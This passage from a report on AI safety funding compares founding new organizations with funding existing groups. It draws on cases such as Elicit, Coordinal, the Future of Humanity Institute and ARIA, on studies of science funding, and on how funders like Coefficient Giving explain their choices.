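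### When the useful part becomes a company

Ought was a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason well. Its main product was Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Ought sold its intellectual property to the new company and transferred most of its staff there.

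A sale like this creates a conflict of interest, because managers could sell a charity's assets cheaply to a company they are about to join. Ought left the decision to three board members who had no conflicting interest in the new company: Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nonprofit lawyers advised them, and they obtained an independent valuation. Ought received shares in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit makes money.

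The board argued that a company could raise more money and grow faster, and didn't describe Ought's research direction as a failure. Elicit did announce $9 million of seed funding and more than 200,000 monthly users. A company also loses customers if its product is bad, but Elicit's customers pay for help with scientific papers, and few of them will notice whether the product does anything for alignment. A donor who funded Ought to advance alignment now depends on the company's managers continuing to care about it.

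A group can also change its legal form before it has produced much. Luthien, the AI control start-up that raised nearly $190,000 after Catalyze's pilot, began converting from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation in 2026. Luthien said that grants moved more slowly than the market for coding agents, and that a start-up program it had joined accepted only for-profit companies. It was still waiting for US tax authorities to confirm that donations to it were tax-deductible. Luthien contacted its existing supporters about their grant money. Donors should expect at least that, since they may not have wanted to fund a company.

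### Small groups that stopped

Coordinal Research, another group from Catalyze's pilot, stopped work in early 2026, and one of its founders published an account of what went wrong. Coordinal wanted to build a platform where researchers could describe a safety experiment and have AI agents run it. It registered as a for-profit company and raised $125,000 in 2025. More than half of that went to computing and contractors, and the rest would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. The founder separated from one partner in October and from another in January.

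The founder then made a final push alone, spending a month and about $30,000 of computing to raise the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. The user-facing app went less well, and a friend who tried it couldn't work out how to use it. The founder was exhausted and decided to continue only with new funding. Coefficient Giving considered a $1 million budget but declined it in April, citing a lack of research experience.

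The idea behind Coordinal was sound. Wen and colleagues' agents have since done the kind of automated safety research Coordinal aimed to do, with a frontier company's resources. The founder admitted to taking on three jobs at once and showing the work to others far too late, but also thought an outside group can rarely build such tools faster than AI companies. One of Coordinal's early tools lost its purpose when Anthropic released Claude Code. A funder should take competition from AI companies seriously when considering any proposal to build general-purpose software, though a founder has some reason to prefer that explanation to blaming their own mistakes.

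The founder also argued that a grant too small for the work can be worse than none, because it keeps people trying without letting them succeed. This is a problem for staged funding, since a trial is informative only if the team can afford to run it, and $125,000 is well below Coefficient Giving's smallest pre-seed grant. But the benchmark results cost only $30,000, and the founder regretted not trying for them six to ten months earlier, so a clearer target might have helped as much as more money.

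After the decision, the founder left Coordinal dormant, with its code, cloud credits and investment agreement still in place. Because the company had hardly any staff, its closure mostly hurt the founder, who had spent savings on it and worked for long stretches without pay.

Other groups close even though nobody has shown that their work failed. AI Safety Support, which helped newcomers enter the field, ran out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on a grant. Its organizer, JJ, was burnt out by then. According to *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, a donor who could have funded another year held back because the fund's silence seemed like a bad sign. The fund was itself short of money, but JJ didn't learn this until a few days after announcing the closure. The charity behind the project survived and kept supporting several other projects.

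Arkose, which encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to work on safety, also closed for lack of funding. Its staff spoke with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. These are self-reports, but they don't suggest failure. Whether an organization closes or survives is therefore weak evidence of whether its direction was good, because both outcomes depend on funding and funders often know little more than the founders do.

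### METR and the Future of Humanity Institute

METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, began as a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for theoretical work. A notice published alongside METR's *Comments on NIST’s draft document “AI Risk Management Framework”* describes the team's departure as the end of an incubation period, after which it became a separate nonprofit. The Center gave the team a legal home while it was small, and the team left with its research program because it was ready, not because anything had failed.

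The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a much less happy relationship with its host. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005. It helped establish the study of existential risk and had around 40 staff at its peak. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, but much of the money went unspent because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring altogether. Sandberg reports that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

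The AI governance team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The rest of FHI could not hire or raise money from 2020 onward, according to its closing statement. Its lead researchers gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a single page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website that day. Sandberg wrote his history of FHI partly to preserve the record.

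Most of this account comes from FHI's side. In a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford thanks the researchers and calls the decision difficult but gives no reason. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford. Whatever the faculty's reasons, neither the funder's money nor the researchers' wish to continue could save the institute, because the university employed the staff and controlled the accounts. A funder who sets up a center inside a university should ask beforehand whether the team could leave and take the unspent money with it.

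FHI also changed direction several times without any crisis. It worked for years on the ethics of human enhancement, then moved most of its effort to AI around 2010 because its members thought AI would matter more. This was easier because most researchers had contracts of two or three years, and FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, so the institute could keep going while most of its staff changed. These terms are hard on the people who have to leave, and senior researchers with other options may refuse them.

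### What happens on the other routes?

A professor whose research direction fails can switch to another and keep the job. The professor loses some time and perhaps a grant renewal, but has no organization to defend. This makes it easier to abandon the direction, though a professor who built a reputation on a theory may be as reluctant to give it up as any founder.

Students are in a weaker position. A student three years into a PhD on the failed topic has to write a thesis about it anyway or start again with less time, possibly under a professor who has lost interest. An extra year would cost a funder about $88,000 under Coefficient Giving's limit on overhead. A funder who wants labs to attempt risky problems could promise to pay for that year if the project fails, so that students don't bear the risk.

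| Route | Who usually decides to stop | What happens to the people | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | The professor, or the funder by not renewing | The professor stays; students and postdocs may be stranded | Successes become papers, failures often don't |
| Established nonprofit | Its managers | Staff can often move to another team | Depends on the managers |
| Independent researcher | The researcher or the funder | The income stops | Often hard to find |
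| New organization | Founders and board, or a sole funder in practice | Everyone may lose their job unless there is a new program | May disappear with the website |

Independent grants are the easiest for a funder to end, but the funder can also learn the least from them, as Sempere's trouble in tracing results suggests. An established nonprofit with several teams probably handles failure best, if its managers are willing to close a team. In 2020, MIRI considered hosting several approaches because its leaders had become less sure which one was best.

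### Can a funder plan for failure?

A funder can set a closing date at the start. The organization then has to make a new case to continue, and staff know how long their jobs will last. Focused research organizations work this way. But a closing date only helps if someone enforces it. FHI began as a three-year project and lasted 19 years. Sandberg thinks it could have achieved far more with more time, and he considers long-term funding with few restrictions on topic more valuable than large amounts of money. A closing date would also end some research just as it became useful.

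Regular reviews are more flexible, but frequent ones can stop good work as well as bad. In the earlier example of staged funding, 70% of good teams and 20% of weaker ones had promising results after a trial. If a funder held an equally accurate review every year and ended its support after one bad result, only 34% of good teams (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and fewer than 1% of weaker ones would still be funded after three reviews. A funder of slow, theoretical work might do better with one careful review after two or three years.

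The reviewers also need evidence besides the team's own impressions. In December 2019, MIRI's leaders would have told a reviewer that the 2017 program was making steady progress, but they gave up on it a year later. It would help if the team and reviewers agreed at the start on what the team expects to know by the review date and what result would persuade it to stop. Even for theory, the team can, for example, name a theorem it expects to prove or a case its method should handle.

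Wind-down money makes it easier for staff to admit that a research direction has failed. Without it, a director may keep raising money for a doubtful program to avoid dismissing people with a week's notice. Three months of costs for the five-person nonprofit come to $275,000, which could pay for severance, legal work and writing up results. If the promise of that money persuades the organization to close at least three months earlier than it otherwise would, the funder loses nothing. A US charity that closes must pass on any remaining assets for charitable purposes, so the founders can't keep what is left.

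A planned closure also gives people time to hand over what is worth keeping. Alvea, a biotechnology company, wound down after it could find no suitable way forward. As it did so, it worked to transfer its vaccine technologies to partner companies and helped start a nonprofit, Panoplia Laboratories. An alignment group could pass its code, data and unfinished proofs to another lab. If publishing them would be dangerous, it could share them privately with a few researchers who might otherwise repeat the work.

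Alignment funders already use some of these methods. Coefficient Giving's pre-seed grants last 9 to 18 months, so the end of each one is a natural review date. Part of Resolution's grant depends on how well it grows. Grant agreements are mostly private, so it isn't clear whether any alignment funder writes closing dates into an organization's charter or promises money for winding down.

Some founders have voluntarily published post-mortems. Coordinal's is one, and another, *Retrospective*, presents lessons from the failure of AISafety.com, an alignment start-up. Founders who feel ashamed or have moved on to other jobs are less likely to write one, so the published accounts probably leave out many of the worst failures. A funder could require a write-up, whatever the outcome, before making the last payment of a grant. At the small nonprofit's costs, a month of one researcher's time to write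 it would come to about $23,000.

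## What do studies of science funding show about new institutes and grants?

Nobody can yet say which kind of funding works best in alignment, because the field has few organizations, no control group and no agreed measure of success. Older sciences have thousands of grant recipients and decades of papers, so economists and sociologists have been able to study some of the same questions there. Most of their studies measure success by citations, which is a poor measure for gaps in alignment research because a paper on a problem few people study has few people to cite it.

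### Longer grants with room to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US nonprofit, supports selected biomedical scientists, who stay at their own universities and can change projects whenever they like. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared them with similar scientists funded mainly by the National Institutes of Health, whose standard grant has much stricter terms.

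| | Howard Hughes appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Five years | Three years |
| What it pays for | Whatever the scientist chooses | A particular project |
| First review | Lenient | Like any other review |
| If renewal fails | Two more years of money while the lab winds down or finds other funders | The money stops |

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. Azoulay and his coauthors estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, career stage and type of lab. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices. They left out four HHMI investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners whom HHMI would probably never have picked.

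The study's preferred estimate compares how each group's output changed after the appointments. By this estimate, HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39%, papers among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI's scientists also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. These failures make it harder to argue that HHMI's results came only from picking the best people. But its judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to take risks anyway, which the study can't rule out.

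The HHMI study also can't fully separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. HHMI's scientists had bigger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than the others. But their later papers shared about 10% fewer topic keywords with their earlier ones, which suggests they did explore more, and this evidence depends less on budgets.

The two groups published at about the same rate for three years, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A comparison after two years would therefore have shown no benefit from the extra freedom. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, so about 61% of its scientists would pass both. A scientist's publications helped predict the second decision but not the first.

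Alignment funders may not have that long. Under the earlier delay formula, a benefit that arrives after four years keeps 66% of its value if the yearly chance of being too late is 10%, but only 6% if that chance is 50%. But many alignment experiments are much faster than experiments on mice, so the benefits might appear sooner.

Giving researchers freedom also has both benefits and risks for a funder who wants to fill a particular gap. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to support three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop one, but he put most of his effort into it and later shared a Nobel Prize for the result. His example doesn't show how often such choices succeed, because nobody has collected the cases of scientists who ignored their reviewers and found nothing. A professor with the same freedom could also spend money meant for a neglected alignment problem on something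 more interesting.

HHMI's scientists already had labs, university jobs and very strong records, so the results may not apply to a first-time founder or a newcomer with a stipend. The scientists stayed at their universities, so the study compares two ways of funding existing labs and doesn't test whether new institutes do better. If anything, the study supports giving a proven group several years of general support before asking for results.

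### Do small teams have newer ideas?

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products and concluded that small teams were better at finding new directions. That finding, if it holds, would make funding many small organizations more attractive. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans suggested that funders act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, expecting most to fail.

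The finding depends on the disruption index, which looks at how later papers cite a given paper:

Disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

The disruption score is based on the idea that a disruptive paper makes people stop citing what came before it. The score is (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the references. If A is 10, B is 5 and C is 15, the score is 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17.

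A long reference list lowers a paper's disruption score regardless of its content, because later papers are more likely to cite at least one item on the list. Larger teams tend to cite more references. In 2024, Petersen and colleagues controlled for the number of references and citations and found that larger teams scored higher. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that those analyses counted only the first five years of citations. When they ran the same models on papers with longer citation histories, the small-team advantage reappeared at around ten years. They argue that small teams' work takes longer to be recognized. Wu also co-wrote the original study.

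*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) is the most serious challenge so far to the finding that smaller teams are more disruptive. Using 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were about as long as those of single authors. Larger teams then scored higher on disruption whether citations were counted over 2 years or 30, so the number of years counted doesn't explain the reversal.

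They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores. The average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested how well the new and old indexes separate prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six lists of such papers, the new index scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and the old one between 0.26 and 0.79.

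That test may make the new index look better than it is, because a paper scores well on the index by attracting far more citations than its references do, as celebrated papers usually have. Larger teams also tend to be cited more, so the index may partly measure fame. Huang and Xie warn that they can't say why larger teams score higher, or what would happen if a team added an author. The small-team advantage now looks doubtful, but that doesn't mean a funder should make teams bigger.

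Neither side measures organizations. A paper's authors may be three people from a large nonprofit or ten from several universities. Evans's advice may still be good for a different reason. A funder that doesn't know which approach will work can support several, as UK AISI did with 60 awards. Resolution's founders, however, expect better results from pursuing related approaches within one organization.

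### Can money move scientists to a neglected topic?

NIH sometimes reserves money for calls for proposals on particular topics. Its staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps," areas where NIH has no active grants. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used the calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on.

According to Myers's appendix, moving a scientist's next project one standard deviation further from their past work takes about four times as much funding. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra funding at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small change in topic. For a virologist who had just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers gives three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart: a dengue vaccine,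 a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and a method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

Most scientists don't apply for calls outside their area. Being in the top 1% for similarity to a call has roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applies as being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Targeted calls may still be worth the extra cost, because Myers found that they attracted more productive scientists.

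Deciding to apply for a targeted grant may change what scientists work on more than winning it does. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) studied 21 targeted calls by a Swedish foundation between 2011 and 2018, measuring how closely each scientist's papers matched the text of the call. Applicants moved toward the topic more than similar scientists who hadn't applied, but winners moved no faster than rejected applicants.

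There are several possible explanations. Writing a proposal may give applicants ideas and collaborators that they keep even if they don't win the grant. Rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere, or both groups may have been moving toward the topic already. The last two explanations should worry an alignment funder, because they would mean that much of the funded work would have happened anyway. Mancuso and Broström also cite Myers's finding that winners of targeted NIH grants drift away from the topic again after a few years.

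Changing fields is hard even for people with no lab or reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that PhD applicants from another discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, which is encouraging for mentoring programs like MATS.

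Other research suggests that established scientists have less impact the further they move from their past work. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of that research, argues that it doesn't sufficiently explore the benefits of changing direction, and that shifts in journals' preferences might explain part of the effect.

Myers's prices probably don't apply to alignment. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while an alignment theorist can change problems without buying anything. AI agents can also now run experiments that a researcher has never learned to do. But people still need time to understand a new problem, and many would rather keep working on their old one.

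Finding someone whose work is already close to the gap is therefore usually cheaper than paying someone to switch fields. This applies to new organizations as much as to universities, since they also have to recruit their staff from existing fields. It is a reason to fund founders who chose the problem before anyone offered them money, as Timaeus's founders did, but equally to fund a professor who has already published on it.

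### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit that exists for a few years to solve one defined scientific problem. Adam Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and four coauthors argued for FROs in the 2022 *Nature* article *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, saying that some medium-sized projects don't suit universities, investors or government labs. The Federation of American Scientists explains that academic careers don't reward large engineering teams or work that may never produce a paper, and that companies can't profit from tools they give away. According to an excerpt posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the article proposed budgets of $20 million to $100 million over about five years, with milestones fixed in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in a measurement.

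Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch focused research organizations (FROs). (It is a different group from Convergence, the fiscal sponsor.) *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* reports that Convergent Research had launched almost a dozen by fall 2025. Marblestone and Gamick looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 staff and $20 million to $50 million over three to seven years. At the middle of those ranges, an FRO costs about $350,000 per staff member per year, compared with the $275,000 assumed earlier for a researcher at a five-person alignment nonprofit. Some of the difference presumably pays for laboratory equipment.

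The early results are promising but uneven. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute has described methods that let laboratories analyze the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once. E11 Bio, which launched in 2022, is building a system meant to make mapping the brain's wiring 100 times cheaper, but in 2025 that was still a goal. Another FRO supports Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs and has become important for AI systems that prove theorems. Lean already existed when Convergent selected it, so the FRO deserves only part of the credit for its success.

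Marblestone and Gamick originally planned to set milestones years ahead but found that they couldn't choose the right ones. They now advise teams to keep a fixed long-term aim, revise their near-term goals several times a year and agree on points at which to consider stopping. Some founders struggled to make quick decisions or manage a growing staff, so Convergent recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. Raising more money halfway through was also difficult. Hiring was easier than Marblestone and Gamick had feared, though technology companies could still offer higher pay for some positions.

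This is the founders' own account. It doesn't compare focused research organizations (FROs) with existing institutes that received the same money, list failures, or discuss Rejuvenome, an early $70 million project on aging in mice that the Buck Institute and the Astera Institute announced in 2021. Most of the FROs are too young for anyone to know whether other scientists will still use their tools after the organizations close.

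A focused research organization (FRO) suits an alignment gap when a funder can describe the finished product, such as a maintained set of tests for scheming or software that helps researchers look inside large models. It is a poor fit for open-ended theory. Even Marblestone and Gamick think most science doesn't need an FRO, and estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 problems across all fields do.

Convergent Research and ARIA, the British research agency, invited proposals for new organizations in several subjects, including mathematics for safe AI, and received nearly 100. Five teams joined a six-month residency, and the ideas they worked on included hardware for governing AI. In April, Convergent Research (2026) announced the program's first two organizations. One will map connections in living brains, and the other will work on ecology.

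## How have AI safety funders explained their choices?

Alignment funders have mostly had to choose between founding new organizations and funding existing groups without good evidence about which works better. Their public explanations mix reasons about the research, such as a problem nobody is working on, with reasons about the funder, such as having too few staff to assess applications. Other donors have to separate the two, because a reason that depends on one funder's staff or size may not apply to them.

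### Open Philanthropy's uncertainty in 2023

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking, wrote in 2023 that she was "very uncertain about how to think about seeding new research organizations." She was responding to talk that money for AI safety had become scarce. She wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to give more and that she would be excited to fund some new organizations, along with existing grantees, academic projects and training. But people who started an organization after reading her post might not easily get money from her.

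Ajeya Cotra's team at Open Philanthropy was tiny. Three people who had handled its technical AI safety grants left for other roles in 2021. Cotra took over in late 2022 and spent her first months on groups that had lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. By October 2023 she had hired one person. She estimated that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and thought more staff could at least double this.

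Those sums were larger than in several earlier years, when the team had more people, so staff numbers don't fully explain how much it gave. Having fewer staff may help explain its caution about founders, because renewing a grant to a group with a track record takes much less work than checking whether strangers can run an organization. Cotra may have been uncertain about the idea of new organizations, about her capacity to assess them, or both.

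### From an open call to recruiting founders

Shortly before Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals, its grantmaker Peter Favaloro said its spending was low because it had struggled to hire technical grantmakers and had found few projects to fund. He said that when staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

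The two explanations imply different remedies. If staff time were the only limit, new grantmakers could simply approve a backlog of good proposals, but if few good proposals exist, someone has to create them. The 2025 call, which was open to both new and existing organizations, was a first attempt at this. Open Philanthropy justified it by citing steady AI progress and the possibility of human-level AI within a decade.

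In late 2025 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team at what was by then Coefficient Giving, described a more active approach. He thought most activities that would help the world handle advanced AI still had no significant project behind them. His team would decide what was missing, look for a founder with the help of recruiters it was hiring, and reshape the plan around that person's strengths and views. He believed this had worked very well in the past but gave no results that an outsider could check.

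Few of his examples were alignment research. The others included policy work in neglected countries, software to stop the theft of AI models, and technology for verifying treaties. An organization that will build security software is much easier to describe in advance than one that has to find a new theory of how neural networks learn.

The technical team does some of this work too. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) quotes team member Jake Mendel, who spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching research problems to promising researchers and pushing applicants to be more ambitious. Each of these activities can lead to a grant on any of the four routes.

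### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving made its search for founders public in September 2026. Its *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with other industries whose failures can cause serious harm. Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators, and finance has independent auditors, but AI had nothing similar until recently. Coefficient Giving argues that such institutions for AI need founders, and that talented people are scarcer than anything else.

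The comparison is most convincing for work that has to be independent, such as auditing AI companies. It applies less to alignment research, which a professor or an established nonprofit can often do just as well as a new organization.

Coefficient Giving gave two reasons for hurrying when it announced the project. AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may reach the field before it has enough organizations to use the money. Since organizations need time to hire and plan, money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Coefficient Giving also thinks many people, especially employees of the leading AI companies, could achieve more by starting their own projects.

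Tailwind has three stages of funding.

| Stage | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months | Launch the organization and help it grow |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Not stated | Start a large organization with exceptional founders, or expand a proven one |

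Founders don't have to finish one stage before applying for the next. A team that tests a few ideas and makes progress on one within three months can ask for seed money immediately.

Coefficient Giving wants founders who are ambitious, move quickly, care about impact above all and can build excellent teams. It is particularly interested in people with any one of several strengths:

- strong technical ability or deep expertise in machine learning research
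- experience with complex hardware, software or security-critical systems
- experience in auditing or in attacking systems to find their weaknesses
- a history of founding or growing companies, nonprofits, programs or events
- exceptional communication skills
- an excellent record of spotting talent

The published criteria don't require a research record. A founder who wants to do research may still need one, since Coefficient Giving had turned down Coordinal in April for lack of research experience. Habryka and Kidd, who disagreed about much else, also wanted founders of research groups to have research ability.

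Coefficient Giving warns that founders will work in a field where experts disagree about basic assumptions, and will spend years trying to prevent a catastrophe without being able to measure their success. It advises people who can't commit considerable time over several years to join an existing team instead. It also advises founders to consult existing organizations first. Those who still decide to start something new will have gained useful contacts and perhaps some supporters.

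To find people who might not apply on their own, Coefficient Giving is launching a talent scout program, paying a bounty for successful referrals, contacting more people directly and holding pitch days with other organizations. It encourages competitive salaries so that pay doesn't put off good candidates. It automatically rejects proposals that aren't directly about catastrophic AI risk and proposals its software flags as AI-generated. Rejecting the flagged proposals saves staff time but could exclude a good researcher who used AI to polish a proposal.

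Coefficient Giving still makes large grants to existing organizations, so Tailwind doesn't imply a preference for new ones. It announced the project alongside the grant of more than $70 million for Redwood and a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The renewal covers three years and is more than double what Epoch received over the previous four. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. A funder with that much money can pay founders and expand established nonprofits at the same time, but most donors have to choose between them.

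### Funders that leave the projects to others

In 2023, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that even if donations doubled, the fund would prioritize its existing grantees and additional independent researchers over most new organizations. Those researchers would include some who fell below the fund's standard at the time. This was the manager's personal view, and the fund was about to choose a new chair who might have disagreed.

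The fund's small size is enough to explain the preference. Hobbhahn's proposed starter package for a new organization cost up to $500,000, as much as 12 of the fund's average awards, so backing one founder would mean giving up many chances to find a good researcher.

The same manager suspected that other funders concerned with the long-term future lacked either the technical knowledge or the courage to support projects that Open Philanthropy wasn't funding. Instead, they saved their money, followed Open Philanthropy's lead or chose obviously safe grants. If that was right, Cotra's uncertainty made it harder for founders to get money from other funders as well as from her own budget.

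The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders compare the groups that apply, so the balance between new and existing organizations depends partly on who applies. According to Manifund's summary of his priorities, Jaan Tallinn favors restricting AI through measures such as data center certification, liability laws and off-switches. He also wants constructive work, including safety specifications for AI and controls built into hardware. These priorities cover what the money should achieve but not who should receive it.

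Manifund's regrantors decide independently, so they don't need to agree on whether to fund new organizations or existing groups. One regrantor asked for proposals to fund AI safety PhDs, ideally with certain supervisors, and for a service to help students choose a supervisor and topic. The same regrantor also wanted projects that question the field's main strategy. Another, Gavin Leech, gave $97,000 toward a film about people gradually losing power to AI. He explained on Manifund that he admired the filmmakers' earlier AI art and could confirm that their methods cost less than a tenth of traditional production. Anyone can read and challenge such explanations, though many are only a few sentences long.

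Schmidt Sciences gives mainly to academics. Its broader AI program focuses more on beneficial uses of AI and on making AI more capable, according to Manifund. The foundation funds academic research in several sciences, so its decision to fund academics probably reflects its usual practice more than any judgment about alignment.

For its Alignment Project, UK AISI also relied on applicants to propose how to answer the research questions it set. It awarded £27 million to 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. Economists at Yale and MIT could therefore try their ideas without leaving their jobs, and the organizers didn't have to commit to one approach. However, if no applicant wanted to work on a problem, nobody is responsible for it.

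### ARIA plans an organization and drops it

ARIA decided that part of its £59 million Safeguarded AI program needed a new organization, but changed its mind before choosing one. The program aims to give mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe for particular uses. *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), ARIA's call for expressions of interest, describes a plan to pay several groups to spend about four months designing an organization, then choose a single group to do the machine learning research.

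ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a funding call issued that June, offered £18 million to one British nonprofit for work through 2027. ARIA ruled out for-profit companies and universities as direct hosts because it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. A company or university could still apply by creating a separate nonprofit with its own board. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

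ARIA has explained more clearly than most funders why an existing university would not be suitable. It feared leaks of model weights and new algorithms, and wanted a board whose only duty was to ensure that the technology was developed and released for the benefit of humanity. Its application form reflects these concerns by allowing up to 40 pages about the organization and up to 10 about the research.

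ARIA stopped its selection process for a new organization shortly before the October 2025 deadline. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explains that he had come to think he would probably select nobody. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the new organization was meant to develop. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

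By late 2026 ARIA had moved to a very different set of grants. Its *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight research projects, which share £22 million and test whether AI can help prove that important software and hardware are secure.

Because ARIA planned in stages, it avoided committing £18 million to an organization it no longer wanted. But the teams had spent months planning boards, security and fundraising, and more than a year had passed since the 2024 call without the organization starting any research.

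Rapid progress in AI led ARIA to cancel an organization and Coefficient Giving to look for founders more urgently. They could both be right, because ARIA's organization would have developed abilities that AI companies were building anyway, whereas Tailwind asks founders for work that the market won't provide. The case for backing founders therefore depends partly on whether better general-purpose models will soon fill the gap without them.

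### How staff time and legal form steer the money

Funders differ greatly in the size of grant they can manage. The table uses Manifund's figures for 2025, many of which are best guesses. Each average is total giving divided by the number of grants. The staff figures cover AI safety only but include people who don't assess grants.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
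| Coefficient Giving | 226 | $1.8 million | 70 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 89 | $390,000 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 27 | $370,000 | 2 |
| Manifund | 234 | $26,000 | 1 |

A large budget pushes a funder toward organizations even if small grants achieve more per dollar. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If that person can investigate 20 grants, the grants have to average at least $1.5 million. A year of an independent researcher's work costs about $107,000 in the earlier example, so spending $30 million on such researchers would mean finding and assessing about 280 of them.

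Coefficient Giving has tried to make grant decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He will set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Requiring fewer approvals lets the same staff support more founders, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a bad choice.

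Coefficient Giving also considers an organization's legal form, and is best placed to fund nonprofits. It will consider public benefit corporations, but expects grants to companies to be slower and more complicated. It doesn't expect to fund other for-profit businesses, though it can refer promising ones to investors who care about safety. A founder may choose a nonprofit because it is easier to fund, even when a company would suit the work better.

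Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, notes that donors may firmly object to grants their staff would like to make, which can limit what the staff fund. He rarely found this a serious problem but knew grantmakers who did. Rejected applicants often can't tell whether the funder disliked the research or couldn't support it for another reason.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

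Hazell estimated in March 2026 that between 30 and 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If those people direct $1 billion between them in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

At Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw proposals that seemed worth funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Promising ideas for new projects also went unexplored. He argues that hiring more grantmakers would also increase the money available, because donors give more readily when someone can find and check good projects.

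Hazell's best public example is the first grant to what became MATS, $250,000 in 2019, when the program was a side project run by students. He says many other successes are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders can't verify them. He was about to join another funder, Astralis Foundation, so he had reasons to think well of grantmaking.

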